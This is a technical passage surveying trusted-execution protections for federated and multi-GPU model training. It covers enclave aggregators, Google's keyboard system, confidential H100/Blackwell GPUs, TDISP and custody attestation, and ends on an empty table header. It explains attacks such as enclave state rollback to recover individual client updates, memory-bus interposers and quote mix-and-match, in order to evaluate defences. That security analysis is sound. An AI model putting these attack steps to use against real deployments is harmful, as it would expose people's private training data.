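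The protection PPFL and DarkneTZ offer depends heavily on whether the chip maker encrypted TrustZone's memory. If not, an attacker who holds the device and can read its memory chip can copy the hidden layers directly. Power analysis would be harder against PPFL than against a finished model, because training keeps changing the weights. TEESlice's parameters are fixed once the model is finished, and an attacker has far fewer of them to recover. The attacker can also calculate the inputs to the first slices, since the layers before them are public.

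The signing key is the most valuable target in Sentinel. Anyone who extracts it can write a genuine-looking record for any update without running the training program.

A finished version of ExclaveFL should do much better against eavesdropping, because main memory would hold no signing key for a passive interposer like TEE.fail's to capture. The prototype's software TPM is probably vulnerable, since TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on similar AMD hardware.

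But removing secrets doesn't help if the holder can alter memory. An exclave relies on the launch measurement that Battering RAM falsified, and on a signing key derived from secrets that a voltage glitch can expose.

Faults during training are a problem for all three systems. PPFL would encrypt and send a miscalculated result, and ExclaveFL would sign it. Sentinel might detect a skipped instruction, but it would be less likely to detect a wrong result from the correct instruction.

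### Which clients can take part

The table compares the systems with published cost measurements.

| System | Attacker its designers assume | Parameters hidden from the holder | Evidence of a correct update | Added cost | Test hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPFL | Controls the operating system but follows the protocol | The layer being trained, and optionally the last | None | 2.4 to 7.6 times the time per round | HiKey 960 board |
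| DarkneTZ | Controls the operating system | The last layers, but a thief can approximate them | None | 3% to 10% | HiKey 960 board |
| TEESlice | Controls everything outside the TEE | All privately trained ones | None for training | 1.4 to 12 times slower when answering queries | Desktop with SGX and a GPU |
| Sentinel | Hacks the device through its software | None | Signed record of the program's behaviour | 9% to 20% | Raspberry Pi 5 |
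| ExclaveFL | Controls the host and can read protected memory | None | Signed chain from data to model | 5% to 11% | Cloud servers with SEV-SNP |

No system in the table offers both parameter secrecy and proof of honest training. A developer could try to combine TEESlice with signed records, but the TEE would then have to train the slices and produce the evidence in the same small memory.

These systems are less widely available than their test hardware suggests. TrustZone is common on phones, but the phone maker decides which programs may run in its secure area. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues expected device makers to install DarkneTZ's protected layers on consumer products. An app developer who wants to use PPFL or Sentinel on ordinary phones would also need each manufacturer's cooperation. Apple does not let outside programs run in its Secure Enclave, and most home computers have no TEE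 that could run ExclaveFL.

PPFL also excludes phones whose secure memory is too small for the layer being trained. If these are mostly cheaper phones, training omits their owners' data, which could make the model worse for those owners.

Google's use of Android attestation reaches many more phones because the developer doesn't have to install anything in TrustZone. The evidence is weaker, because Android attestation checks the device and the app but not the training itself. Hospitals and banks can more easily adopt ExclaveFL because there are few of them, they can buy suitable servers, and they may be willing to exclude a partner whose records don't match.

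## Enclaves at the aggregator

Few phones or home computers can train a model inside an enclave, so developers more often put the enclave on the aggregator. This is also the node most worth tampering with, because an attacker who controls it can read every client's update, decide which ones count, and change the model before everyone receives it. Capturing a phone gives an attacker only one person's data and the influence of one update on the model.

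### A protected round

Suppose 50 phones train a shared model, and the aggregator runs in an enclave:

1. The enclave picks the phones for the round at random and produces a quote.
2. Each phone checks the quote before sending anything. In Meta's system for gathering statistics from phones, which *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes, the client checks three things: that the program's hash matches the one published with the source code, that the program started with valid settings, and that the enclave itself generated its half of the key exchange.
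3. The phone trains on its data, encrypts its update with a key that it shares with the enclave, and sends it. The host passes the message on but can't read it.
4. The enclave decrypts the updates, clips or discards suspicious ones, and averages the rest.
5. Only the new model leaves the enclave unencrypted.

The settings matter because an approved program that someone has told to average a single update would return that update unchanged.

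Many aggregators also add random noise to the average to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result can depend on any one person's data. The privacy budget, often written $\varepsilon$, sets this limit, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

### Running the same round twice

An enclave loses its memory when it stops. To survive a crash, it encrypts its state and gives it to the host for storage. The host can't read or alter the saved state, but it can keep old copies and return one of them. This attack, called state rollback, requires no hardware tampering, and memory freshness protection doesn't prevent it because the old state comes from storage.

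Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, show how rollback exposes a client's update. Suppose $k$ clients send the updates $W_1, \dots, W_k$, and the enclave returns their average, $G_1$. The host then restarts the enclave from the state it saved just before the averaging, withholds client $j$'s message, and gets a second average, $G_2$. Multiplying each average by its number of clients gives the two sums:

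$$k\,G_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} W_i \qquad\qquad (k-1)\,G_2 = \sum_{i \neq j} W_i$$

The only difference between them is client $j$'s update:

$$W_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2$$

If four cameras send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 for a parameter, the average is 1.45. Without the fourth camera, it is about 0.933. The host recovers the fourth camera's 3.0 by calculating $4 \times 1.45 - 3 \times 0.933$, which is 5.8 − 2.8. It can recover every update this way with one extra run per client.

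Robust aggregation doesn't stop the host from linking individual updates to clients. Krum returns a single client's update, and the host can identify that client by withholding clients one at a time until the result changes. It can then remove that client and repeat the process with the rest. For 50 clients, this takes at most about 1,300 runs.

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* that if the enclave adds new noise each time, the host can repeat the run and average the noise away. Averaging a hundred runs reduces the noise by a factor of ten. If the enclave adds the same noise each time, subtracting one run's result from another's cancels it. The enclave therefore has to limit how often it processes the same data, and it needs a record of past runs that the host can't roll back.

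A host can also isolate one client without any rollback by filling the round with fake clients whose updates it already knows (a Sybil attack). Noise that the enclave adds protects against this, provided the host can't repeat the round.

Rollback can damage the model as well as expose data. The host can rerun the random selection until it leaves out the clients it wants to exclude. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, an attacker kept out every client with pictures of trucks. The finished model recognised 12.5% of trucks, compared with 84.0% when the researchers' defence was in place.

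### Spreading the record over several servers

DIST-FL, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose, uses $2f+1$ servers with enclaves and tolerates malicious hosts on up to $f$ of them. The servers share an append-only ledger, a record that they can add to but not erase. One server leads each round:

1. The random seed that selects the clients is already in the ledger, so the leader can't draw again.
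2. The leader circulates a list of the updates it has received, and the other servers forward any that are missing.
3. The leader waits for confirmations from $f+1$ servers. At least one of these must be honest, and that server will have forwarded any update it received that the leader tried to ignore.
4. The leader's enclave averages the updates and adds the encrypted result to the ledger before revealing it. If the host rewinds the enclave and tries again, the ledger already contains a result for that round.

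Wu and colleagues ran the system on 50 cloud machines with SGX in three cities. They simulated up to 3,400 clients, with at most 50 taking part in each round. They report six times the throughput of comparable secure systems. One of the alternatives they tested puts every client's update in the ledger instead of just the average. Another uses multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the others' data. They stopped both tests early because progress was so slow:

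| System | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave, no rollback protection | 1,210 seconds | 84.2% |
| DIST-FL | 2,350 seconds | 84% |
| Every update in the ledger | 2,480 seconds, unfinished | 33% |
| Multi-party computation | 2,097 seconds, unfinished | 39% |

Wu and colleagues' claim that DIST-FL matches the performance of a single enclave is true of its accuracy but not its training time, which was nearly twice as long. Multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL on the smallest model (0.9 megabytes) but much slower on larger ones.

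DIST-FL works only if different people control the servers, since a company that runs all of them controls more than $f$ of them. Wu and colleagues also assume that nobody can read an enclave's memory. Using more servers makes that assumption riskier, because the servers all derive the same key for each round. An attacker who breaks into any one enclave can decrypt every update sent under that key.

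### Letting clients audit the server

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) describes a design that needs only one server with an enclave. Clients check that the server's host hasn't rolled the enclave back to an earlier state.

Their system protects a form of training called DP-FTRL, which correlates each round's noise with the noise from earlier rounds. This reduces the total noise and makes the model more accurate, but it also makes rollback more dangerous. A host can run a round with one real client, whose update is $u$, and fake clients that all send zeros. The result is $u + z$, where $z$ is the noise. The host then rewinds the enclave and repeats the round with only fake clients, which gives $z$. Subtracting the second result from the first reveals $u$.

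Never saving the state doesn't solve the problem, because the host can tell honest clients that the enclave has crashed, then secretly continue with fake clients. The noise in these extra rounds reveals information about the noise that protected the honest clients in earlier rounds.

In Takagi and Hasegawa's design, the enclave signs a record of each round that includes a hash of the previous record. It also picks random clients to audit the next round, and it can't proceed until enough of them have signed. Honest auditors sign each point in the chain only once, so they would refuse to sign the same point again for an enclave that had been rewound.

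Suppose there are 129 auditors and the enclave needs 86 signatures. Two conflicting versions of a round would need 172 signatures, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign both. If 10% of clients are dishonest, a random group of 129 contains about 13 of them. Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that if another 10% of clients drop out, 129 auditors keep the chance of a successful rollback to at most one in 100 million over a training run of 10,000 rounds with 10 million clients. An auditor receives about 5 kilobytes and returns 64 bytes. A client would audit on average about once in eight such runs.

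The design's weak point is its reliance on a trusted registry to certify that no more than 10% of clients are dishonest. A phone company might be able to certify this, but a network where any volunteer can register a thousand identities could not. The operator also proposes which clients are available as auditors. If only half of the clients are online, dishonest ones could make up 20% of the pool, and the enclave would need more auditors.

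Auditing doesn't help if someone reads the enclave's memory. The enclave keeps the seed that generates all the noise, so an attacker who extracts it can remove the noise from every model released so far.

### Google's keyboard models

Google now trains models for its Android keyboard in server enclaves. Phones encrypt and upload their training data instead of gradients, and the servers do all the training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this major change from the original form of federated learning. The paper still calls it federated learning because it defines the term by people's control over their data, not by where the computation happens.

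Each phone encrypts its data with a public key from a key service, which also runs in enclaves. The phone attaches a policy listing the programs that may process the data, and the key service gives the decryption key only to enclaves running those programs. The phone uploads data only if the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public log, so outsiders can inspect the code.

The key service also prevents rollback. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that several copies of the service store the decryption keys together with records of how programs have used the data. An operator who restarts every copy to erase the records also erases the keys, which makes the data unreadable.

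Daly and colleagues give the example of a training program that saves its state every round and releases a model every ten. If it crashes in round 206, it can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't resume from an earlier state, because it would then release round 200's model again with different noise.

Moving the training to servers had practical benefits. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices over 38 days. The new one collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days. Training an English model took three weeks instead of two months and used about a third of the privacy budget, with no loss in typing speed. The largest models so far have 10 million parameters, far fewer than current language models.

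The operator can still see which uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. The key service deletes old keys on a schedule, but it gets the time from the operator, who could slow the clock to keep data readable for longer than promised. Wu and colleagues note that the original 2024 design doesn't stop an operator from withholding some clients' data to bias the model.

Most importantly, people must trust whoever runs the data centre not to attack the hardware. Eichner and colleagues excluded bus probing from their threat model in 2024 because they considered it very sophisticated and knew of no defence. TEE.fail showed the following year that it could be done cheaply. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker doesn't collude with the operator, and they don't yet protect against side channels.

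### Farms in New York and California

*Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller system for farms. It has run for six months at three sites in New York, where it finds plants in photographs to help monitor soil nitrogen. It has also run for ten months with data from ten weather stations in California, where it predicts water loss from soil and plants. Raspberry Pi computers train the models locally, and an aggregator in a confidential virtual machine on a public cloud combines their updates. Training on the Raspberry Pis takes up most of each round, so the enclave adds less than 2% to the time per round.

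Lei and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, although participants may try to learn what they can from it. The farms therefore have to trust the cloud provider not to rewind the aggregator or attack the hardware. The researchers acknowledge that recent software attacks on SEV-SNP could breach the enclave, and they rely on the provider to install security updates.

With only three sites, the enclave can't hide much on its own. Without noise, two sites could subtract their own updates from the total to find the third's.

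### What a broken enclave reveals

An attacker who can read the aggregator's protected memory sees every update in plaintext and can try to reconstruct the training data from them. In Google's new system, an attacker who read the memory of one copy of the key service would get the keys to every stored upload that hadn't expired, and wouldn't need to reconstruct the data.

A forged quote could have much the same effect, because the key service would give a false machine the decryption keys. The public log would look normal because it lists approved programs, not the machines that run them.

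Masking protects updates from a compromised enclave only if the enclave doesn't have access to the masks. In Papaya, Meta's federated learning system, clients mask their updates by adding random numbers and send the enclave the encrypted seeds that generate those numbers. The enclave then doesn't have to load large updates, but anyone who breaks into it can use the seeds to remove the masks.

In the older method called secure aggregation, clients agree on the masks among themselves. For each pair, one client adds a random number and the other subtracts it:

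$$(u_A + r_{AB} + r_{AC}) + (u_B - r_{AB} + r_{BC}) + (u_C - r_{AC} - r_{BC}) = u_A + u_B + u_C$$

No server knows the random numbers, so even a compromised aggregator reveals only the sum of the updates. But an attacker who runs clients B and C can subtract their updates from the sum to get A's. The clients also have to exchange several messages to coordinate, which Lei and colleagues considered impractical on unreliable rural networks.

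Whether noise survives depends on who adds it. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributions. Suppose there are 100 clients, and hiding any one of them requires noise with a standard deviation of 10:

| Who adds the noise | Noise in each update | Noise in the sum | Protection if the enclave is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave | 0 | 10 | None |
| The clients, sharing it equally | 1 | 10 | A tenth of the intended noise |
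| Each client, in full | 10 | 100 | Full |

Full protection substantially reduces accuracy. Lei and colleagues measured how well their New York model outlined plants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 without noise and 0.71 when the enclave added noise with a budget of 10. When each site added its own noise, it scored only 0.55, even with a very loose budget of 100. Models trained at a single site without noise scored between 0.58 and 0.72, so the site with the best model gained nothing from joining, even when the enclave added the noise. The California model lost less accuracy, but when each station added its own noise, it needed a budget of about 63 to come close to the accuracy it reached with a budget of about 10 when the enclave added the noise. Budgets between 1 and 10 are common in practice.

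Sharing the noise works much better with secure aggregation, because an attacker who breaks the aggregator then sees only a sum that already contains all the noise. Google's previous system did both. Fake clients could leave out their share of the noise, and outsiders couldn't verify what the server did, but the system didn't depend on an enclave to keep individual updates secret. Eichner and colleagues suggested adding multi-party computation as a backup in case enclaves fail, but the system now in production relies on the enclaves alone.

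Masks also hide malicious updates. An enclave can't clip an update it can't read, so a client could multiply its update by 100 unnoticed unless it had to prove that the update was within the limit. A few hospitals that know each other might accept that risk to protect against a broken enclave, but a network of anonymous volunteers probably needs the filters more than the masks.

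## Confidential GPUs in multi-node training

An aggregator only filters and averages updates, which an ordinary processor can do inside an enclave. Training a large model takes GPUs, and until recently a confidential virtual machine lost its protection when it used one, because the GPU received the model and data unencrypted. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode in its Hopper server GPUs (the H100 and H200) and extended it with Blackwell (B200 and B300). Most nodes in *Agora* had consumer cards, which lack this mode.

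### Joining a GPU to a virtual machine

The hypervisor assigns whole GPUs to a confidential virtual machine, and the GPU's driver runs inside that machine. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and the messages that a driver exchanged with an H100. The two sides establish trust as follows:

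1. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of its firmware. A firewall then closes most of the GPU to the host.
2. The driver and the GPU carry out a key exchange and derive session keys from the result. An H100 uses 44 of them, so that different channels and directions have different keys.
3. The virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from its firmware measurements.
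4. The virtual machine checks the certificates back to Nvidia, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. Only then does it let programs use the GPU.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every address in the block of control registers visible to the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 addresses returned other values. Nvidia hasn't published what most of these registers do.

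The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can also read. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it there, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag that exposes any alteration. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends also keep a counter, which changes the encryption of every message. An old message fails the check because the counter has since changed. The PCIe link to the GPU therefore has the freshness guarantee that server memory lacks.

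Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands but not the data used to track them, so the host could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They couldn't determine whether the path that carries the training data and the model is secure, because it runs through closed Nvidia software.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection within a server, and through switch chips. The two generations protect this traffic differently:

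| Where the data is | Hopper server, eight GPUs | Blackwell server, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's main memory | Encrypted, without freshness | Encrypted, without freshness |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Encrypted, with freshness | Encrypted, with freshness |
| NVLink | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Switch chips | Trusted and attested | Not trusted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext inside the package | Plaintext inside the package |

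Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for speed. A volunteer with a Hopper server and equipment fast enough to tap NVLink could read the gradients the GPUs exchange. No published work on these GPUs reports anyone doing this.

### Why the processor remains the weak point

A memory-bus interposer works because server memory plugs into a slot. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips inside the same package as the GPU itself, so there is no slot, and the traffic never crosses the circuit board. An attacker would have to open the package and probe connections packed closely together, with a good chance of destroying the GPU. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its promises. (Its RTX Pro 6000 server card also has a confidential mode, but that card's memory chips sit outside the GPU's package.)

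Whoever holds the node can attack the confidential virtual machine more easily than the GPU, because the virtual machine's contents are in main memory, where interposers work. Code and data pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and the virtual machine also has the session keys and the authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

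DDRop shows what this could mean. Its debug-mode attack on TDX's default integrity mode would expose the session keys, which the attacker could use to decrypt the traffic on the PCIe link. A rogue virtual machine makes even this unnecessary. The start-up sequence proves the GPU's identity to the virtual machine, not the other way round, so a genuine GPU will accept commands from a rogue machine and copy the model out for it. (An attacker who can forge the virtual machine's quote can also borrow a GPU report from another computer, as TEE.fail demonstrated.)

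Nertney and Mandakolathur's goals for confidential computing include preventing leaks through interposers on both PCIe and main memory. Nvidia can protect PCIe, but protecting main memory depends on Intel and AMD, which exclude memory interposer attacks from their threat models.

### One gradient exchange

In each step of data-parallel training, the GPUs must add up their gradients, usually with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU sends only to the next one in a circle. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, traced where encryption happens in this process.

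With three GPUs, each divides its gradients into three chunks. Suppose the first chunk contains a single number, which is 2 on GPU 0, 3 on GPU 1 and 4 on GPU 2. If the links between GPUs are encrypted, it travels like this:

| Step | Sender | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU 0 encrypts 2 and adds a tag | GPU 1 checks the tag, decrypts and adds 3 | GPU 1 has 5 |
| 2 | GPU 1 encrypts 5 and adds a tag | GPU 2 checks the tag, decrypts and adds 4 | GPU 2 has the total, 9 |
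| 3 | GPU 2 encrypts 9 and adds a tag | GPU 0 checks the tag and decrypts | GPU 0 has 9 |
| 4 | GPU 0 encrypts 9 again and adds a tag | GPU 1 checks the tag and decrypts | GPU 1 has 9 |

The other two chunks travel at the same time from different starting points, so in every step each GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another. For $n$ GPUs there are $n-1$ steps to add up the chunks and $n-1$ to distribute the totals. Each GPU therefore performs

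$$2 \times 2(n-1) = 4(n-1)$$

cryptographic operations, which is 8 for three GPUs, 12 for four and 28 for eight. If someone alters a chunk on the way, the tag doesn't match and the exchange fails, so tampering with the link can stop the training but not poison it. The tags don't help if a GPU sends a false gradient in the first place.

Training software sends gradients in batches while the GPU is still computing the rest, which hides most of the communication time. With $k$ batches on $n$ GPUs, the number of operations rises to $4k(n-1)$. On four GPUs, ResNet-50, a small image classifier, needs 5 batches and 60 operations per iteration. GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142 batches and 1,704 operations.

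### An emulated slowdown

Lee and colleagues measured how much encryption slowed the training of six models. With four GPUs, an iteration took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, the figures were 16 and 81.8. If real servers slowed down this much, training large models with encryption would be impractical.

Much of the slowdown came from sending many small batches. The default setting produced 145 transfers of 44 megabytes for GPT-2-XL, and a larger setting produced 9 transfers of 430 megabytes. Each larger transfer took only 1.6 times as long to encrypt and check, although it contained almost ten times as much data. With the larger setting, GPT-2-XL on four GPUs took 3.03 times as long as without protection. Even larger batches brought no more improvement, because the number of transfers fell only to 8 while each one took much longer.

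Lee and colleagues emulated Nvidia's encryption between GPUs rather than measuring it, because no public driver supported confidential training on several GPUs at the time. They wrote their own AES-GCM programs, ran them on the GPU's general-purpose cores, and added them to ordinary training. They compared this emulation with a real confidential H100 and got training times within 16% for the image models and about 1.3% for the language models. That comparison used one GPU, so it tested the link between processor and GPU but could not test the exchange between GPUs that dominates their results.

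The emulation doesn't match Hopper or Blackwell servers. Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits that run at close to link speed, according to the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. GPT-2-XL was also an extreme case because each GPU had room for only one training example at a time. Each GPU finished its training computation quickly, then had to encrypt gradients for the entire model.

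### Measurements on real servers

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from low overhead figures. But their method is sound, because they ran each job with and without protection on the same machine and changed nothing else. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) did much the same on H200 and B300 servers and found considerably higher overhead. They work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves for its customers.

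Verma and Drean give the loss in throughput. Converted into extra training time, the results compare as follows:

| Training job on eight GPUs | GPU | Extra time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion parameters | B200 | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Dense model, 41 billion, BF16 | B200 | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Dense model, 41 billion, FP8 | B200 | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
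| Gemma 4 31B, all parameters | H200 | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all parameters | B300 | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 42% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 48% | Verma and Drean |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. FP8 is an 8-bit number format.)

For the dense model in BF16, a training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. A run of 100,000 steps would take 18.3 days instead of 16.1. Two extra days is acceptable for protecting a valuable model, provided that the protection works.

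Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole cost of training to encrypted traffic between GPUs. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. (They list this as a 10% drop, but it is 16%.)

Verma and Drean's H200 server also slowed down, even though its NVLink traffic was in plaintext, so encryption can't explain all of their results. They found that confidential mode adds a fixed delay of roughly 10 to 15 microseconds to every exchange between GPUs on both generations, and they suspect Nvidia's firmware is the cause. On a B300, the CPU also takes 26 microseconds instead of 7.4 to give the GPU each instruction. These delays matter most when the GPU has little to do between them, so LoRA, which trains few parameters, slows down more than training the whole model. This may also be why Asad and Grunseid got better results with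 training steps of 14 seconds, although the two teams also used different training software.

Confidential mode also prevents Blackwell's switch chips from adding up gradients. Normally they can do this themselves, so the data doesn't have to travel around a ring. In confidential mode they receive only ciphertext, which they can't add, so the GPUs have to do the work. Hopper's design treats the switches as trusted, so they can still add gradients, but the data crosses the links in plaintext.

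The FP8 result is harder to explain. Without protection, an FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, compared with 13.95 in BF16. This doesn't fit Asad and Grunseid's explanation that smaller numbers speed up the arithmetic but not the traffic, so the traffic becomes a larger share of a shorter step. Their advice to use BF16 for confidential training on this setup is still sensible.

All these tests were short. Verma and Drean ran each job once in each mode, usually for 80 to 100 steps, so differences of a few percentage points may mean little. Neither team's measurements included start-up and attestation time. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but that figure is for inference, not training.

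### From one machine to the next

An eight-GPU server can keep its gradients on NVLink, but a larger run has to send them over a network. Data centres normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the network card read GPU memory without involving the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. Gradients must instead travel from the GPU to the confidential virtual machine, over the network to another virtual machine, and from there to its GPU. If the virtual machines encrypt their connection, the gradients go through three rounds of encryption and decryption.

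The link between GPU and processor is the slow part, because encryption on the processor's side runs in software. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Using more processor threads didn't help, since Nvidia's software uses only about one core per GPU for encryption. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed to 5.4 gigabytes per second. However, eight GPUs can work in parallel, each with its own core.

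Let $G$ be the size of the gradients, $m$ the number of GPUs in a server, $r$ the speed of each GPU's link and $H$ the number of training steps between exchanges. If the GPUs share the load equally, sending the gradients out and bringing the result back adds

$$t = \frac{2G}{m\,r\,H}$$

to each step. The 41-billion-parameter model has 82 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each, or about 10 gigabytes per GPU. That takes about a second in each direction, excluding the network. An exchange at every step would therefore add 2 seconds to a step of 15.8 seconds, or 13%, if the GPUs had to wait for it.

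The estimate depends on the transfer speed, on which sources disagree. Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 gigabytes per second for transfers to the GPU, and at that speed the transfer in that direction would take almost 3 seconds. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 gigabytes per second for the type of memory that programmers usually choose for speed, and 15 for ordinary memory, so a simple software change could make transfers considerably faster.

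Exchanging less often almost eliminates the delay. The participants in *Covenant-72B* trained for 30 steps between exchanges, which would reduce the two seconds to 0.07 seconds per step, less than 0.5%, even before compression. Losing GPUDirect RDMA hardly matters for volunteers anyway, because their internet connections are far slower than the path through the host. Sending 82 gigabytes at one gigabit per second takes 11 minutes. The loss mainly affects data-centre clusters that synchronise at every step.

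The detour through main memory also creates a security risk. Within a Blackwell server, gradients can go directly from GPU to GPU, but those bound for another server sit in main memory until the virtual machine sends them. An interposer that drops a write could leave an old gradient there, which the virtual machine would then encrypt and send as new. A checksum calculated on the sending GPU and verified on the receiving GPU could catch this, as long as the attacker hasn't also taken over the virtual machine.

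Nvidia is also making the protected unit larger. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as a single security domain. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start selling it in the second half of 2026. A training run that fits in one rack wouldn't need the slow path for its gradients, but few volunteers will have access to such a rack.

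### What TDISP would change

The bounce buffer is needed when a confidential virtual machine cannot safely give a device access to its private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for providing that access safely. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and firmware before accepting it. The device can then read and write private memory directly, which removes the extra copying, and hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link, which replaces the software encryption. The processor and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

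Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA would work again if the network card also supported TDISP. Gradients could then go directly from the GPU to the network card, bypassing main memory. However, the developer would have to trust the network card, and the data would still need to be encrypted before it left the building.

TDISP was not ready for this use by mid-2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur presented it in August 2025 as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible processors, firmware and drivers. But Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for Nvidia's driver 590, Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that support had not yet shipped for their server.

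Incomplete Linux support is part of the delay. Linux added basic link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, lists four phases for the complete feature: encrypting the link, locking and accepting the device, allowing direct access to private memory, and attesting the device. The AMD code that Kardashevskiy submitted that month was for the second phase, and the speed gain comes with the third. The Intel code that Xu (2026) submitted in March, in *PCI/TSM*, only encrypted the link, which is the first phase.

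Even when it arrives, TDISP may do little for training within one server, where most traffic is between GPUs and doesn't use PCIe. It also leaves the virtual machine's private memory in the same slots with the same encryption, so a holder with a DDRop interposer could still take over the machine that controls the GPUs.

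## Proof of location, custody and an unopened case

Every attack on the memory bus requires someone to open the machine, so a developer who can't fix the memory encryption can still ask who is able to open the case. A custody endorsement is a signed statement of who physically controls a machine, and the verifier checks it along with the quote. Flashbots, a company that builds TEE-based services for the Ethereum blockchain, notes that physical access is also a problem outside anonymous networks. Health institutes that train a shared model on patient data face it if separate companies own the hardware, manage the host and run the enclave.

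### Two signatures from one chassis

Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which requires two signed statements. One is the ordinary TDX quote, whose certificate chain leads to Intel. The other comes from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified as its own. The verifier needs evidence that both came from the same chassis.

In a managed cloud, the provider runs the hypervisor and gives each virtual machine a TPM emulated in software (a virtual TPM). As the machine boots, measurements of the same components go into the TDX registers and the virtual TPM's registers. The virtual TPM's registers 2 to 5, for example, cover the kernel and boot parameters, as the TDX register RTMR 1 does. The two sets of registers use different formats, so a program has to work through the boot log to compare them. This version depends on the provider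 running the virtual TPM honestly.

The stricter version is for customers who rent a whole server and install their own hypervisor, which the verifier has no reason to trust:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM program and a small attestation agent, and records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers contain the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
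3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and checks both quotes, the hash, the registers and the provider's certificate for the physical TPM.

Matching registers don't identify a machine, because any two servers running the same software have the same values. The provider's certificate does that.

### The mix-and-match attack

Suppose a volunteer has a tampered server at home and rents an untouched one from Google. The verifier sends a nonce and asks for a TDX quote and a TPM quote. The home server supplies the TDX quote, and the rented one supplies the TPM quote. Both quotes are genuine and contain the nonce, and the registers match because the volunteer installed the same software on both servers. A verifier that checks nothing else will conclude that the enclave is in Google's building.

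DCEA detects this because the TDX quote must also contain the hash of the TPM's signing key, and the home server has a different key. A more careful attacker would forward every TPM request from the home server to the rented one from the start, so that the home server's quote contained the hash of the rented server's key. This works only if the virtual TPM on the rented server answers requests from another machine. If the approved program refuses them, the attacker must modify it, which changes registers 17 and 18 and disables the key. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) adds that time limits on the replies can expose forwarding over a long distance.

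Rezabek and colleagues prove formally that the design ties the enclave to the certified machine, assuming nobody can forge a hardware signature. TEE.fail breaks that assumption. Someone who has extracted the home server's key could write the rented server's hash into a forged quote. However, they couldn't hide which processor the key came from, because Intel's certificate for the key contains a processor identifier. A verifier can stop this attack by also checking that the identifier belongs to the cloud provider.

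### Two seconds per check

Rezabek and colleagues timed each part of the process over 500 runs:

| Step | Managed virtual machine | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
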